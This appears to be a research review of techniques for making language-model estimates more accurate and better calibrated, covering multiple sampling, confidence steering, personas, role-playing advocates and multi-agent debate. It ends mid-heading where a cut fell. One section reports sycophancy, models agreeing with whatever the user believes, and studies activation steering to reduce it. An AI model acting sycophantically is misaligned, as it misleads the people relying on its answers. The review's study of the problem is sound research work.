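Asking for weights raised the error on both kinds of problem, apparently because the extra task made the estimates themselves worse. When Jhang ignored the weights and averaged the same estimates equally, the errors were almost unchanged, at 10.56 and 2.18. One worked answer beat any list because these problems depend more on calculation than on judgment, so the results may not carry over to forecasts.

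### Why a list is not a sample

Estimates in a list lack the independence that makes averaging work, because the model generates its second estimate from text that already includes the first. Suppose the first estimate has an error of c + n₁, where c is the error that every answer shares and n₁ is random noise with variance s². If the model then places two estimates above the first and two equally far below it, the mean of all five equals the first estimate, so its noise still has variance s². Estimates from five separate conversations could be just as scattered, but the noise in their mean would have variance s²/5.

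The values in the list about Tomasz rise in order around 2%, the model's single answer, and describe how uncertain one belief is. That may be useful, but it does not provide four more opinions.

Dependence between estimates could help if the model produced later estimates that erred in the opposite direction from the first, but this would require some information about the direction of the first error. Dialectical bootstrapping has the same requirement.

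The order and format in which a model lists its estimates can also affect the estimates. In a small pilot, committing to one estimate before listing five others seemed to reduce errors. Jhang then preregistered a larger test with four models and found no overall benefit from either committing to one estimate first or listing the estimates from low to high.

### Steering confidence up and down

Language models often report too much confidence in their answers. When asked to count objects, GPT-3.5 gave 100% confidence to answers that were right only about half the time. In *SteerConf*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2025) try to correct this by pushing the model toward both higher and lower confidence and measuring how far it moves. Their method has five steps.

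1. Ask the question under five instructions: very cautious, cautious, ordinary, confident and very confident. The very cautious prompt tells the model to "give low confidence on almost all of the answers", and the very confident prompt tells it the reverse. Each reply includes an answer and a confidence.
2. Compute the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the five confidences.
3. Compute how consistent the confidences are, as 1/(1 + σ/μ). This is 1 if they are identical and falls as they spread out.
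4. Find the share of replies that give the most common answer.
5. Multiply the three results:

combined confidence = μ × (share agreeing) × 1/(1 + σ/μ)

Suppose a model counts seven objects under four of the instructions and eight under the very cautious one. Its confidence, from the very cautious instruction to the very confident one, is 40, 80, 85, 90 and 95%. The mean is 78% and the standard deviation is 19.6 points, or 0.25 of the mean, so the consistency is 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.80. The share of answers that agree is also 0.80. The combined confidence is 0.78 × 0.80 × 0.80, or about 50%. If the model had given the same answer with 78% confidence every time, the combined confidence would have been 78%.

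The next table compares SteerConf's results with those of other methods, averaged over five sets of exam and reasoning questions. ECE is in percentage points. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so at 50%, confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

| Method | GPT-3.5: ECE | GPT-3.5: AUROC | Llama 3: ECE | Llama 3: AUROC |
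|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary answer | 25.0 | 56.4 | 12.2 | 56.5 |
| Five guesses listed in one reply | 17.8 | 65.2 | 18.6 | 54.1 |
| Five ordinary answers | 18.7 | 73.0 | 13.9 | 65.2 |
| Five answers after misleading hints | 17.3 | 69.6 | 13.5 | 70.3 |
| SteerConf (five answers) | 11.7 | 75.4 | 7.5 | 74.5 |

The row on misleading hints comes closest to testing opposition. The prompt gives the model false information, and the researchers check whether it keeps its answer. This method uses as many answers as ordinary resampling and combines them by the same kind of consistency rule, so the comparison is fair. Its ECE was lower than resampling's by only 1.4 points for GPT-3.5 and 0.4 for Llama 3. Its AUROC was lower for GPT-3.5 and higher for Llama 3.

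SteerConf gained much more, but it changed the combining rule as well as the prompts. Its rule can only lower the mean confidence, because both multipliers are at most 1. The prompts also lower confidence on balance. In tests with GPT-3.5, the very cautious instruction lowered average confidence by 15 to 26 points, while the very confident one raised it by at most 5. Averaging that pair would lower confidence by about 6 to 13 points, depending on the questions. Similarly unequal pushes helped the anchored human crowds, and they help here because the model is known in advance to be overconfident.

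The same pushes can worsen calibration when the model is not very overconfident. SteerConf reduced GPT-3.5's ECE on questions about dates from 30.8 to 6.7, but it raised Llama 3's ECE on business ethics from 7.8 to 13.6.

The higher AUROC shows that SteerConf does more than lower every confidence score by the same amount. Models apparently changed their answers or confidence more on questions they got wrong, so the size of the change helps identify wrong answers. None of the five prompts contains an argument for a different answer, so this benefit comes from measuring how easily the model's responses change.

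SteerConf's final step uses the combined confidence to choose one of the five answers, which lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy from 64.9% to 61.4%. Taking the most common answer instead raised accuracy to 66.8%, with almost the same ECE (12.9 against 12.6), so it is the better choice for a user who wants both accuracy and calibration.

### Rating invented rivals

A model that knows little about a claim may accept it simply because it appears in the prompt. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, call this suggestibility. In their example, a model that has never heard of Kang Ji-hwan might give 60% confidence to the claim that he was born in 1980 and, in a separate conversation, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. He can't have been born in both years, so the total of 120% shows that the figures are inflated.

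Their method, DiNCo, uses such contradictions to correct the model's confidence:

1. The model answers the question and invents several rival answers.
2. In separate conversations, it rates its confidence in its own answer and in each rival.
3. DiNCo adds up the confidences and divides the confidence in the main answer by the total. If the total is below 1, it leaves the confidence unchanged.
4. The model answers the original question several more times, and DiNCo finds the share of these replies that match the main answer.
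5. The final confidence is the average of the results of steps 3 and 4.

In the same example, suppose the model's answer is 1980, and it also gives 30% to a second rival, 1985. The three confidences add up to 1.5, so step 3 reduces the 60% to 0.6/1.5, or 40%. If three of five new replies are 1980, step 4 gives 60%, and the final confidence is 50%. If the model knows a person's birth year, it might give 95% to the right year and 1% to each rival. The total would then be below 1, so step 3 would leave the 95% unchanged.

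Some rival answers overlap, such as "1980" and "the early 1980s", so a small language model trained to detect contradictions reduces the weight of those that repeat one another or do not conflict with the main answer.

DiNCo and repeated sampling each used about ten calls. DiNCo used half of its calls on rivals and half on new answers. The table shows ECE in percentage points on two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA for the small models and the harder SimpleQA for the last two.

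| Model | Stated confidence | Agreement among ten answers | DiNCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 24.0 | 23.6 | 9.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.7 | 23.3 | 17.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.9 | 6.5 | 4.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 30.0 | 30.3 | 12.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.7 | 22.0 | 8.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.9 | 17.0 | 8.8 |

DiNCo used 32% more computation than ten ordinary samples, so the two were not matched exactly. But with Qwen3-8B, even 100 ordinary samples, which used 7.6 times as much computation as DiNCo, did not reach its calibration. More samples cannot expose a wrong answer that the model gives nearly every time, but the model's ratings of rival answers provide a different kind of evidence. On 1,000 TriviaQA questions, the total confidence that Qwen3-8B gave to ten candidate answers tended to be higher when its own answer was wrong.

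DiNCo's rival answers conflict with the model's own answer, but no prompt tells the model to adopt or defend them, so they are not opposing perspectives by the definition used here. The gain comes from measuring how readily the model accepts a suggestion. The model has to rate each candidate in a separate conversation, because if it saw them all together, it could make its confidences add up to 100% by simple arithmetic, which would hide the contradiction.

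Part of the gain also depends on access to the model's internal probabilities, which many companies do not offer. In the main tests, Wang and Stengel-Eskin asked the model whether an answer was correct and used the probability of the word "Yes" as its confidence. When they used only written replies from GPT-4.1, the ECE was 16.1, still better than the 22.0 for repeated sampling. But confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well (AUROC fell from 75.0% to 60.5%), and the Brier scores were almost identical (0.251 and 0.252).

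### Anchors and warnings about bias

Considering the opposite removed two-thirds of an anchor's influence on German car experts, so anchoring is a natural bias to test it on in models. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, measured anchoring in 11 models. Most of their questions first asked whether a quantity, such as the number of fjords in Norway, was above or below a given figure, and then asked for an estimate. The others mentioned an irrelevant number, such as the one a slot machine had stopped on. Each model answered every question 100 times per condition, except Qwen3-235B, a large reasoning model, which answered the above-or-below questions only 30 times. The share of questions with clear anchoring ranged from 22% for Qwen3-235B to about 61% for the smallest model.

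They then tried seven remedies on two small models. The next table shows the share of questions with clear anchoring under three of them.

| Remedy | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 40.0% |
| An instruction to think carefully | 36.8% | 43.0% |
| A second turn to refine the answer | 38.4% | 48.0% |
| Setting a standard first, then rethinking | 24.7% | 40.8% |

Asking for a refined answer, the model's version of a plain second guess, made anchoring more common in both models. Deciding on a standard before answering helped only Llama. The researchers did not present any of the remedies as a test of considering the opposite, and it is still unknown whether arguments against the anchor would work on models.

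Stronger models may have less anchoring to remove. Jhang gave models anchors that were 1.5 times too high or too low and said that a random-number generator had produced them. On a scale where 0 means no influence and 1 means that estimates move as far as the anchors do, Qwen3-8B scored 0.95, while GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 were only slightly affected, partly because they knew the answers. Asking for five estimates reduced Qwen3-8B's score to 0.34 but raised gpt-oss-120b's from 0.04 to 0.20.

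Models may also overcorrect. Jhang told models the outcome of an event, then instructed them to set it aside and say how likely it had seemed beforehand. Four set-ups gave the outcome a slightly lower probability than they had without knowing it, whereas hindsight bias would have raised the probability. Jhang does not identify a cause, but the result resembles the overcorrection that Mussweiler and colleagues warned about in people.

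General warnings against bias also have mixed effects. *CogBias* (2026) reports accuracy with and without debiasing instructions, averaged over three models. With the instructions, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 24.3% on questions testing the framing effect (being swayed by wording), but fell from 42.8% to 21.8% on questions about hyperbolic discounting (overvaluing immediate rewards). The instructions may have suppressed rules of thumb that were giving right answers.

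### Varying the prompt on purpose

A user can spread the same number of answers over many prompts instead of using just one. This has been called "opinion fuzzing", after fuzzing, a method of testing software with many varied inputs. The statistical case for it holds even if the prompts don't oppose one another.

Suppose each wording of a question shifts the model's estimate by some amount, and these shifts average zero over all reasonable wordings, with variance g². Each answer also has its own noise, with variance s², and every answer shares the error c. If a user collects N answers, divided equally among P wordings, the expected squared error of their average is

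c² + g²/P + s²/N

Averaging ten answers to one wording does not reduce g². If g² and s² are both 100, that average has an expected squared error of c² + 110, while averaging one answer to each of ten wordings gives c² + 20. A wording's bias stays the same each time it is repeated, just as a visitor to the Dutch casino keeps the same personal bias however often they guess.

The formula assumes that all the wordings are equally good, which is often false. In a preregistered test by Jhang, asking for probabilities on a scale from 0 to 13 instead of 0 to 100 raised the average error by about 7 percentage points. Including that wording in a set would add error as well as variety. Similarly, a persona that shifts the estimate may also make it worse. A user should therefore check each wording on questions with known answers before adding it to the set.

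Varying the prompt can also show how stable an estimate is. If the forecast stays near 0.35 across ten neutral wordings of a question, the wording matters little, though all ten answers could be wrong in the same way. If the forecast ranges from 0.2 to 0.7, any single answer deserves little trust, and the points on which the answers disagree suggest what to investigate next.

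## Assigned personas and opposed roles

Assigning a persona is one way to vary a prompt on purpose. Opposed personas can improve a judgment only if they change which questions a model gets wrong, not just how its answers sound (the second premise). The group must also gain more accuracy from the extra spread among its answers than each answer loses (the third premise). Most experiments have tested characters and professions. Fewer have assigned opposite sides, and in those, models sometimes refused to stay on the side they were given.

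### What personas cost small models

Ferreira and colleagues tested 23 open-weight models, from 0.6 billion to 109 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Each model answered 100 questions in each of four subjects and wrote biographies of 40 computer scientists. Three agents debated for three rounds, with or without personas. The control was a vote over nine independent answers from the same model. The table gives average accuracy in percent, which for the biographies is the share of checkable claims that were correct.

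| Task | One agent | Debate | Vote over nine answers | Debate with very different personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 | 90.0 |
| School mathematics problems | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 | 88.5 |
| Academic multiple choice | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 | 75.2 |
| Common-sense questions | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 | 73.9 |
| Mean of these four | 80.4 | 84.4 | 84.8 | 81.9 |
| Biographies | 54.6 | 55.6 | 64.6 | 51.8 |

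The persona teams scored 1.5 points higher than a single agent. But with the number of answers held equal, they scored 2.9 points lower than the vote and 2.5 points lower than the same debate without personas.

Results vary widely around these averages. On arithmetic, Ministral 3 8B fell from 96% in ordinary debate to 54% with personas, while Phi-4 rose from 66% to 93%. The biography result depends on the judge model. Personas lowered scores by 7.4 points when a Google model judged, but not when either of two OpenAI models did.

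The 50 characters in these teams include a Soviet-era bureaucrat, a stand-up comedian and an infant who cannot yet speak. A few take a side, such as a pessimist who expects the worst and a contrarian who always argues against the majority. Most do not, so the experiment tests variety more than opposition. Some characters also have aims that conflict with answering correctly. A model playing the prankster, whose motive is to introduce "creative chaos", could follow its instructions by giving a wrong answer. Ferreira and colleagues also wrote 50 milder professional characters, but used them only for early calibration. A persona such as a careful economist might reduce accuracy much less.

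### From similar personas to different ones

If variety among personas helps, teams of very different characters should beat teams of similar ones. To test this, Ferreira and colleagues needed a number for how different three personas are. They fed each description into the model that would play it and recorded the resulting internal activations as a vector. The similarity of two personas is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For three personas with pairwise similarities a, b and c, the measure of diversity is the determinant of the table of similarities:

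D = 1 + 2abc − a² − b² − c²

D is 0 for three identical personas and 1 for three at right angles. It is about 0.007 if all three similarities are 0.95, and about 0.78 if they are all 0.3.

Fifty personas make 19,600 possible trios. For each model, the researchers ranked every trio by D and tested eleven: the most similar, the most different, and nine spaced between them. The next table shows how many percentage points the two extremes fell below the same debate without personas.

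| Task | Most similar personas | Most different personas |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics problems | −4.3 | −2.7 |
| Academic multiple choice | −4.2 | −1.3 |
| Common-sense questions | −7.3 | −4.4 |
| Biographies | −7.1 | −3.8 |

Near-identical personas did the most harm. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that adopting any persona worsens a model's performance, an effect they call a "persona tax", and that using diverse personas recovers part of the loss. They suggest that similar personas push all three agents toward the same mistake, which a vote cannot remove, whereas different personas lead to different mistakes.

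The first half of that conclusion is well supported, since every trio in the table did worse than no personas. The explanation for the recovery is weaker. If different characters made different mistakes, their first answers should have disagreed more often than those of similar characters, but within a given model and task, the correlation between a trio's place on the ladder and its first-round disagreement averaged −0.01. Another possibility is that the most similar trio happened to consist of harmful characters. Individual personas differed by up to 21 points in how much they hurt performance, and the similar trios were mostly characters who judge everything by a single measure. An experimenter could distinguish between these explanations by running three copies of each character, then mixing the same characters.

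The more important result for the second premise is that disagreement stayed flat. Ferreira and colleagues made the characters as different as they could, by the model's own internal measure, but the answers became no more varied. Their measure may be part of the reason. The trios that were most different by that measure were only fairly different in ordinary meaning, at around the 73rd percentile according to a separate program that compares the meanings of sentences.

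The experiment lacks a useful arm in which nine different personas answer independently and a vote decides the final answer. Without it, the results don't separate the harm of answering in character from the effect of personas reading one another's answers.

### What small models can show about large ones

Small models were chosen deliberately because they still make mistakes on school mathematics problems and cost little to run. This makes them suitable for testing whether an apparent benefit remains in a fair comparison. A leading model already solves nearly all of these problems, which leaves little room for any method to help, and thousands of control runs on one would be expensive.

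They are weaker evidence about the size of the persona tax elsewhere. The tax was smaller in more capable models (a rank correlation of 0.46 across the 23 models), and Ferreira and colleagues suspect that staying in character uses up capacity that small models need for the question. Prompt length does not explain the tax, since the descriptions were all 11 to 19 words long and length accounted for less than 9% of the differences between personas. On academic questions, Llama 4 Scout, the largest model, scored 87% with very different personas and 83% with nine votes. The corresponding scores were 91% and 89% on common-sense questions, and 94% and 96% on school mathematics. These differences could be luck, since they come from one model and 100 questions per task.

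Even if personas cause no loss of accuracy in the best current systems, they would outperform a vote without personas only if they made the errors less alike. The experiment measured only whether answers were right or wrong, so it doesn't show whether personas affect calibration.

### Two thousand synthetic economists

Forecasting gives a larger model more room for error. In *Prompting for Policy*, Iadisernia and Camassa (2025) had GPT-4o answer the European Central Bank's quarterly survey of professional forecasters as 2,368 different economists. The survey collects forecasts of inflation, core inflation (which excludes energy and food), growth and unemployment in the euro area. They drew the personas from a public collection of about 370 million written descriptions and ran 50 rounds of the survey, from 2013 to 2025. For comparison, they ran each round 100 times with the persona description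 removed and everything else unchanged.

Deleting the personas made no measurable difference to the accuracy of GPT-4o's forecasts. The typical errors with and without personas differed by 0.01 percentage points (p = 0.31). GPT-4o was about as accurate as the human panel in both cases.

The synthetic economists also agreed with one another almost completely. Their forecasts of the next year's inflation had a standard deviation of about 0.04 percentage points, against 0.24 for the human experts. The ambiguity decomposition implies that averaging forecasts reduces their mean squared error by their variance, which was about 0.04², or less than 0.002, for the synthetic economists. In the rounds up to 2023, their median forecast missed the next year's inflation by about 0.95 points on average, so its mean squared error was at least 0.9. Averaging thousands of these forecasts would therefore remove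 roughly 0.2% of their squared error, compared with about 6% for the human panel by the same rough calculation.

The prompts may have made the bunching worse. Each one contained the central bank's latest press release and current economic data, and the two researchers also list the human panel's past median forecasts as part of the prompt. A past median is a strong anchor for any forecaster, with or without a persona. GPT-4o may also have memorized the outcomes of most rounds, because only the last six came after its training data ended.

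More importantly, the study did not test opposing outlooks. Iadisernia and Camassa wanted neutral experts, so they filtered out every persona with an outlook, rejecting descriptions with phrases such as "skeptical of" or "optimistic about". One of the rejected personas was an economist who was hopeful about American growth but worried about deflation. The study shows that professional backgrounds add nothing to a well-informed prompt, and the researchers suggest trying adversarial perspectives next.

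Studies disagree about whether professional backgrounds improve accuracy. According to Iadisernia and Camassa, Anne Hansen and colleagues simulated the equivalent American survey using personas that described the education, employers and roles of its real participants, and found that accuracy fell when they replaced those personas with a generic forecaster. Nobody has yet shown whether the descriptions of real participants or something else in the set-up explains the different results.

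A persona can also include advice about method. *How AI Forecasts AI Jobs* (Osborn, Valecha et al., 2025) compared seven professional roles on forecasts of the job market. Its human-resources manager is told to "cap implausible year-over-year spikes", and its industry researcher to expect a return to equilibrium after shocks. Any difference between the two could come from these rules rather than from the roles. No role was best throughout. The human-resources manager had the lowest error on annual job postings but the second-highest on short-range forecasts of AI-related jobs. The AI specialist had the second-lowest error on AI-related jobs and the highest on annual postings. The comparison did not include a prompt without a persona, so it cannot show that any of the personas helped. On quarterly postings, a simple moving average had a mean squared error of 526, compared with 1,335 for the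 best persona.

### Prompts that contain their own opposition

A user who wants one forecast can also put both sides into one prompt. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* compared 37 prompt variations with a bare request for a probability, using four models from 2024 and 100 questions about events in December of that year. Each model gave one forecast per question for every prompt, so no prompt benefited from extra answers. The next table shows the prompts closest to using opposing perspectives, plus ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Negative changes in the Brier score are improvements.

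| Prompt | Change in Brier score | Average distance of forecasts from 50% (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Bare request | 0 | 13.4 |
| Reason step by step | −0.011 | 17.2 |
| List pros and cons | −0.009 | 15.2 |
| Premortem | −0.008 | 15.4 |
| Critique the answer | −0.004 | 16.5 |
| Simulate a debate | −0.003 | 13.9 |
| Act as a superforecaster | −0.001 | 17.1 |
| Simulate a dialogue | +0.009 | 13.9 |
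| Propose several answers, evaluate them, choose one | +0.033 | 17.5 |

In a premortem, the forecaster imagines that the outcome is already known and explains how it came about. A superforecaster is someone with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments.

Only the last row's score differs reliably from that of the bare request, and it is worse. None of the self-opposing prompts did better than plain step-by-step reasoning, so the small gains from listing pros and cons, if real, may come simply from reasoning before answering. In a simpler analysis, listing pros and cons and running a premortem each appeared to help significantly, but neither result remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of prompts tested. A second study combined the premortem with a prompt to imagine different scenarios, and added two early reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. The combination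 scored 0.004 worse than the bare request, a difference well within chance.

The results do not establish that the prompts had no effect. The standard error of each change was about 0.0055, so the data are still compatible with an improvement of 0.02 from listing pros and cons, which would be useful in forecasting. The table does provide evidence against the worry that a two-sided prompt necessarily pulls forecasts toward 50%. The simulated debate left them about as far from 50% as the bare request did, and listing pros and cons moved them slightly further away.

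### A hawk and a dove

In *Macro Economists in the Machine*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026) assigned conflicting outlooks to two copies of GPT-4o mini. The hawkish agent focused on inflation and expected tight monetary policy, while the dovish agent gave more weight to jobs and recovery. Each week from October 2023 to February 2026, both read the same seven economic indicators and rated 15 commodity-related funds from −2 (hold less) to +2 (hold more). If their ratings differed by more than 0.15 on average, each agent read the other's ratings and could revise its own, for up to two rounds. The system then averaged the two sets of ratings.

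| Strategy | Annual return | Return divided by volatility |
|---|---|---|
| Hawkish agent | 7.74% | 0.57 |
| Dovish agent | 7.61% | 0.56 |
| Debate between them | 7.69% | 0.57 |
| Fixed rule, no language model | 7.11% | 0.53 |
| No economic forecasts | 6.68% | 0.52 |

The debate's ratio of return to volatility was only 0.001 above the average of its two members' ratios. Since the final step is an average, this is what one would expect if reading the other side's ratings contributed nothing.

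Wang and colleagues describe the benefit of debate as protection against the dove's "miscalibrated prior". But the difference between hawk and dove was not significant, and an investor in 2023 could not have known which would do better over the next two years. If neither outlook is known in advance to be better, averaging them is a sensible precaution. A neutral agent might provide the same protection with half the model calls, but the experiment did not include one. The experiment also did not measure forecast accuracy. It measured returns, which also depend on how the portfolio responds to the ratings. This portfolio responded cautiously, changing each fund's basic share by at most half.

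### Advocates that abandon their side

The hawk and the dove had evidence that could be read either way. An advocate's task is harder when the evidence refutes the assigned claim. *When Roles Fail* (Dietrich, 2026) examines what language models do in that case. In its system, three models rate each political statement: a critic, a balanced evaluator and a charitable advocate that looks for what is valid in it. Every advocate also receives a fact-check from another model.

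Dietrich used 30 statements in English and 30 in German, such as the claim that algorithmic trading has made financial markets more stable. In the tests of single roles, an advocate assessed each statement five times, and each assessment included a score for factual quality from −2 to +2. Another model, Mistral Large, then classified the advocate's reasoning as critical, balanced or charitable. The table shows how often the reasoning matched the assigned role for the English statements.

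| Advocate's factual score | Charitable advocate (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | Critic (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | No cases | 100% |
| −1 | 0% | 78% |
| 0 | 51% | 0% (two cases) |
| +1 or +2 | 100% | 0% |

Claude kept the charitable role whenever it judged that the facts supported a statement and dropped it whenever it judged that they contradicted the statement. Mistral Large, in the same role, stayed charitable in 31% of the contradicted cases in English and 17% in German. Roughly six in ten of Claude's responses outside the role in English read as criticism of the statement, while about seven in ten of Mistral's were merely balanced.

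Dietrich argues that charity toward a false claim is harder to sustain than criticism of a true one, and compares this with Karl Popper's view that one counterexample can refute a theory that no number of confirmations can prove. The table doesn't support the comparison. The 78% in the critic's column comes from statements that the critic judged to be flawed, which are easy to criticize. On statements it judged to be sound, the critic kept its role 0% of the time, the same rate as the charitable advocate on the unsound ones.

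Part of the effect comes from the instructions. Dietrich's original prompt instructed the charitable advocate to always give the fact-check precedence, and Claude stayed charitable in only 10% of its assessments. A revised prompt asked for the valid core of a statement even when the facts were against it, which raised the figure to 39%. It still required the advocate to acknowledge contradictions honestly.

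The sample is also small, with effectively 30 cases per language, because five runs on one statement are not five independent tests. The advocates supplied the factual scores, so the table compares two parts of the same assessment and has no outside measure of the truth. No person checked the classifications in bulk. Mistral Large did the classifying, including of its own output in the comparison with Claude, which may have widened the gap between them.

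### Is a lapse a defect or a safeguard?

An advocate that changes sides is defective for a reader who wants the best case for each side. A panel set up with a critic, a moderate and a defender may end up with two critics, and a reader who treats their agreement as independent confirmation will be too confident.

An advocate's failure to stay in its assigned role can make the average estimate more accurate. Suppose the evidence puts the chance that a claim is true at 10%. If both advocates keep to their roles and estimate 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 0.5 and its expected Brier score is 0.25. If the defender's estimate drops to 0.2, the average is 0.15 and the expected score is about 0.09, close to the best possible. The same kind of unequal shift helped the anchored human crowds.

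Listeners learn nothing from the mere fact that an assigned critic objects, but they learn something when an advocate drops its case because the evidence is bad. A system could record how readily each advocate drops its case and use that as evidence, much as SteerConf uses changes in a model's answers to set its confidence.

All of this depends on the fact-check being right. An opposing view is most valuable when everyone else has accepted a mistake, but an advocate that yields to the shared fact-check will also accept its mistakes. How well a model keeps to its role can also depend on the source of the fact-check. When Dietrich replaced Gemini's fact-checks with Perplexity's, which reported 2.5 contradictions per German statement instead of 1.3, Claude's fidelity to the charitable role in German fell from 48% to 33%. In the earlier notation, an error in the fact-check becomes part of c.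 Giving the critic its own sources would protect against such errors better than ordering it to be stubborn. A stubborn persona may also distort how a model weighs the evidence, which the section on advocates before a judge examines.

### Steering a model toward a skeptic

The best case for a critical persona concerns sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with whatever its user believes. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, reduced it without writing a persona into the prompt. They used activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations while it runs:

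1. Take the average activations of a model while it plays a role, such as a skeptic.
2. Subtract its average activations as an ordinary assistant. The difference is a direction that leads toward the role.
3. Multiply this direction by a chosen strength and add it at one layer in the middle of the network.

The role vectors came from an existing library and were not designed to affect sycophancy. Kelkar and colleagues compared them with a vector built for that purpose from about 2,000 labelled questions. In each of the 300 philosophical questions in their test, a user states an opinion and the model then picks one of two answers. The table shows how often the model sided with the user and by how many percentage points steering changed that rate.

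| | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement without steering | 59.7% | 84% |
| Skeptic | −9.6 | −18.1 |
| Devil's advocate | −8.7 | −16.6 |
| Judge | −9.3 | −4.4 |
| Vector built for sycophancy | −8.9 | −20.9 |

A model can also agree less by contradicting everything, including true claims. To check for this, the researchers gave Qwen eight true claims and eight false ones, such as that water is a chemical element. Under the skeptic and judge vectors, it gave the correct fact all 16 times, as it did without steering. Under the devil's advocate vector, it did so 13 times, and the other three replies were inconclusive. This fits the roles, since a skeptic doubts claims until there is evidence, while a devil's advocate opposes them regardless.

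The safety check covered only 16 easy claims, so even with no errors, a true error rate of up to about 17% is still plausible. Another AI model marked the replies knowing which condition each came from, and many of the saved replies were cut off at 500 characters. The claims also left no room for improvement, so the test could show only that skepticism did no harm to accuracy. Philosophical opinions can't show whether accuracy improved either, because they have no answer key.

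A role's name does not reliably predict its effect. Steering Gemma toward a "contrarian" or a "scientist" reduced its sycophancy, but Qwen became less sycophantic when steered away from either role. Qwen also responded to random vectors of the same strength, which reduced its preference for the user's answer by an average of 0.76 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 1.82 for the skeptic vector. The random vectors' effects varied so much that the skeptic vector's effect was not far outside their range. Random vectors had very little effect on Gemma, so the evidence for the skeptic vector is stronger there.

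Steering alters the model's computation directly, so these results do not show that typing "You are a skeptic" would work equally well. They do suggest that critical roles could help in a way that averaging cannot. A user's opinion in the prompt adds to c because it pushes every sample in the same direction, and a role that weakens this push would reduce c.

To test whether a critic improves accuracy, an experimenter needs questions with known answers, where the user or an earlier model has suggested a wrong answer. The experimenter should compare a group that includes the critic with one that has another ordinary member instead. For example, in a panel of models that proposes medical diagnoses, the designated challenger is worth including only if the panel makes more mistakes when an extra diagnostician takes its turns. The experimenter should also count the correct diagnoses that the panel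 abandons because of the challenger.

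## Debate among models compared with voting

Voting only counts the answers that agents give independently. In a debate, agents read one another's answers and then answer again, so an agent can correct a mistake after seeing a better solution or abandon a right answer after seeing a worse one. Debate is worthwhile only if the corrections outnumber the new errors and carry through to the group's final answer.

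### Two original protocols

In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) ran such debates among copies of ChatGPT. One problem described a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The first agent guessed 40 rubies and gave a total of 225. The second calculated 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, for a total of 595 gems. After reading this, the first agent accepted the 140 rubies but wrongly subtracted 35 from the emeralds and answered 560. It reached 595 only after another round.

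Du and colleagues did not tell these agents to disagree. They found the agents rather "agreeable", and prompts that made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers.

Debate among three agents over two rounds solved 81.8% of arithmetic problems and 85.0% of school mathematics problems. A vote among three agents solved 69.0% and 81.0%. The difference on the school problems could be due to chance, and the debate generated at least twice as many answers as the vote.

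Part of debate's early advantage may also have come from the program that extracted the answers. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tested a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, on the same kind of school problems. With the original study's extraction method, debate scored 75.3% and voting 67.0%. When they told the model to write its final answer in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7% and voting 94.0%. The original method had marked many right answers as wrong, more often for voting than for debate.

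The second protocol assigns opposing sides. Liang, He and colleagues (2023) used it in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* to try to stop a model from sticking to a wrong answer when it reviews its own work. An affirmative debater answers first. A negative debater, prompted to disagree, then gives its reasons and its own answer. A third model acts as judge and either ends the debate or asks for another round.

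One puzzle used to test debate asks how many times a circle turns as it rolls once around a circle three times as wide. The answer is 4, because the centre of the small circle travels around a circle with four times its radius. Dividing one circumference by the other gives 3, and the model kept giving that answer when it reviewed its own reasoning. In the debate, the opposing side pointed out the extra turn. On 200 such puzzles, GPT-3.5 was right 26.0% of the time with one answer, 29.5% with a vote and 37.0% with the debate.

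Both protocols still have a good reputation. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents them as ways to reach more accurate answers.

### How much agents should agree

Opposition has an advantage on these puzzles because their writers chose them for having an attractive wrong answer, so a debater who must reject the first answer will usually be rejecting a mistake. Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) showed how much this matters in *Should we be going MAD?* by adding one sentence to the prompts, telling an agent to agree with the others a given percentage of the time.

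In the protocol with assigned sides, GPT-3.5 did better on two sets of medical questions when the negative debater was told to agree more, and better on the counterintuitive puzzles when it was told to disagree. On 376 medical licensing questions, varying how often debaters were told to agree changed accuracy by about 15% in this protocol and about 5% in the protocol without sides. An instruction to agree 90% of the time moved the assigned-sides protocol from the worst method on the full medical test to the best.

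The contrast follows from simple arithmetic. Let p be the chance that the first answer is right, g the share of wrong first answers that opposition corrects, and h the share of right first answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is

(1 − p)g − ph

so opposition helps only if g/h is greater than p/(1 − p). On the puzzles, which Smit and colleagues turned into a choice between two answers, a single agent was right about half the time, and opposition has to correct wrong answers only slightly more readily than it spoils right ones. On the medical test, where a single agent was right about 60% of the time, it has to correct them one and a half times as readily. At 90% accuracy, the ratio is nine.

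The best level of agreement may depend on the model as well as the questions. The 90% setting that worked for GPT-3.5 also worked for GPT-4, but not for Mixtral, an open-weight model. The researchers also chose this setting using questions from the same collection they used to report the result, so the gain on new questions may be smaller. Before this tuning, debate did not reliably outperform voting.

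### Why debate can leave expected accuracy unchanged

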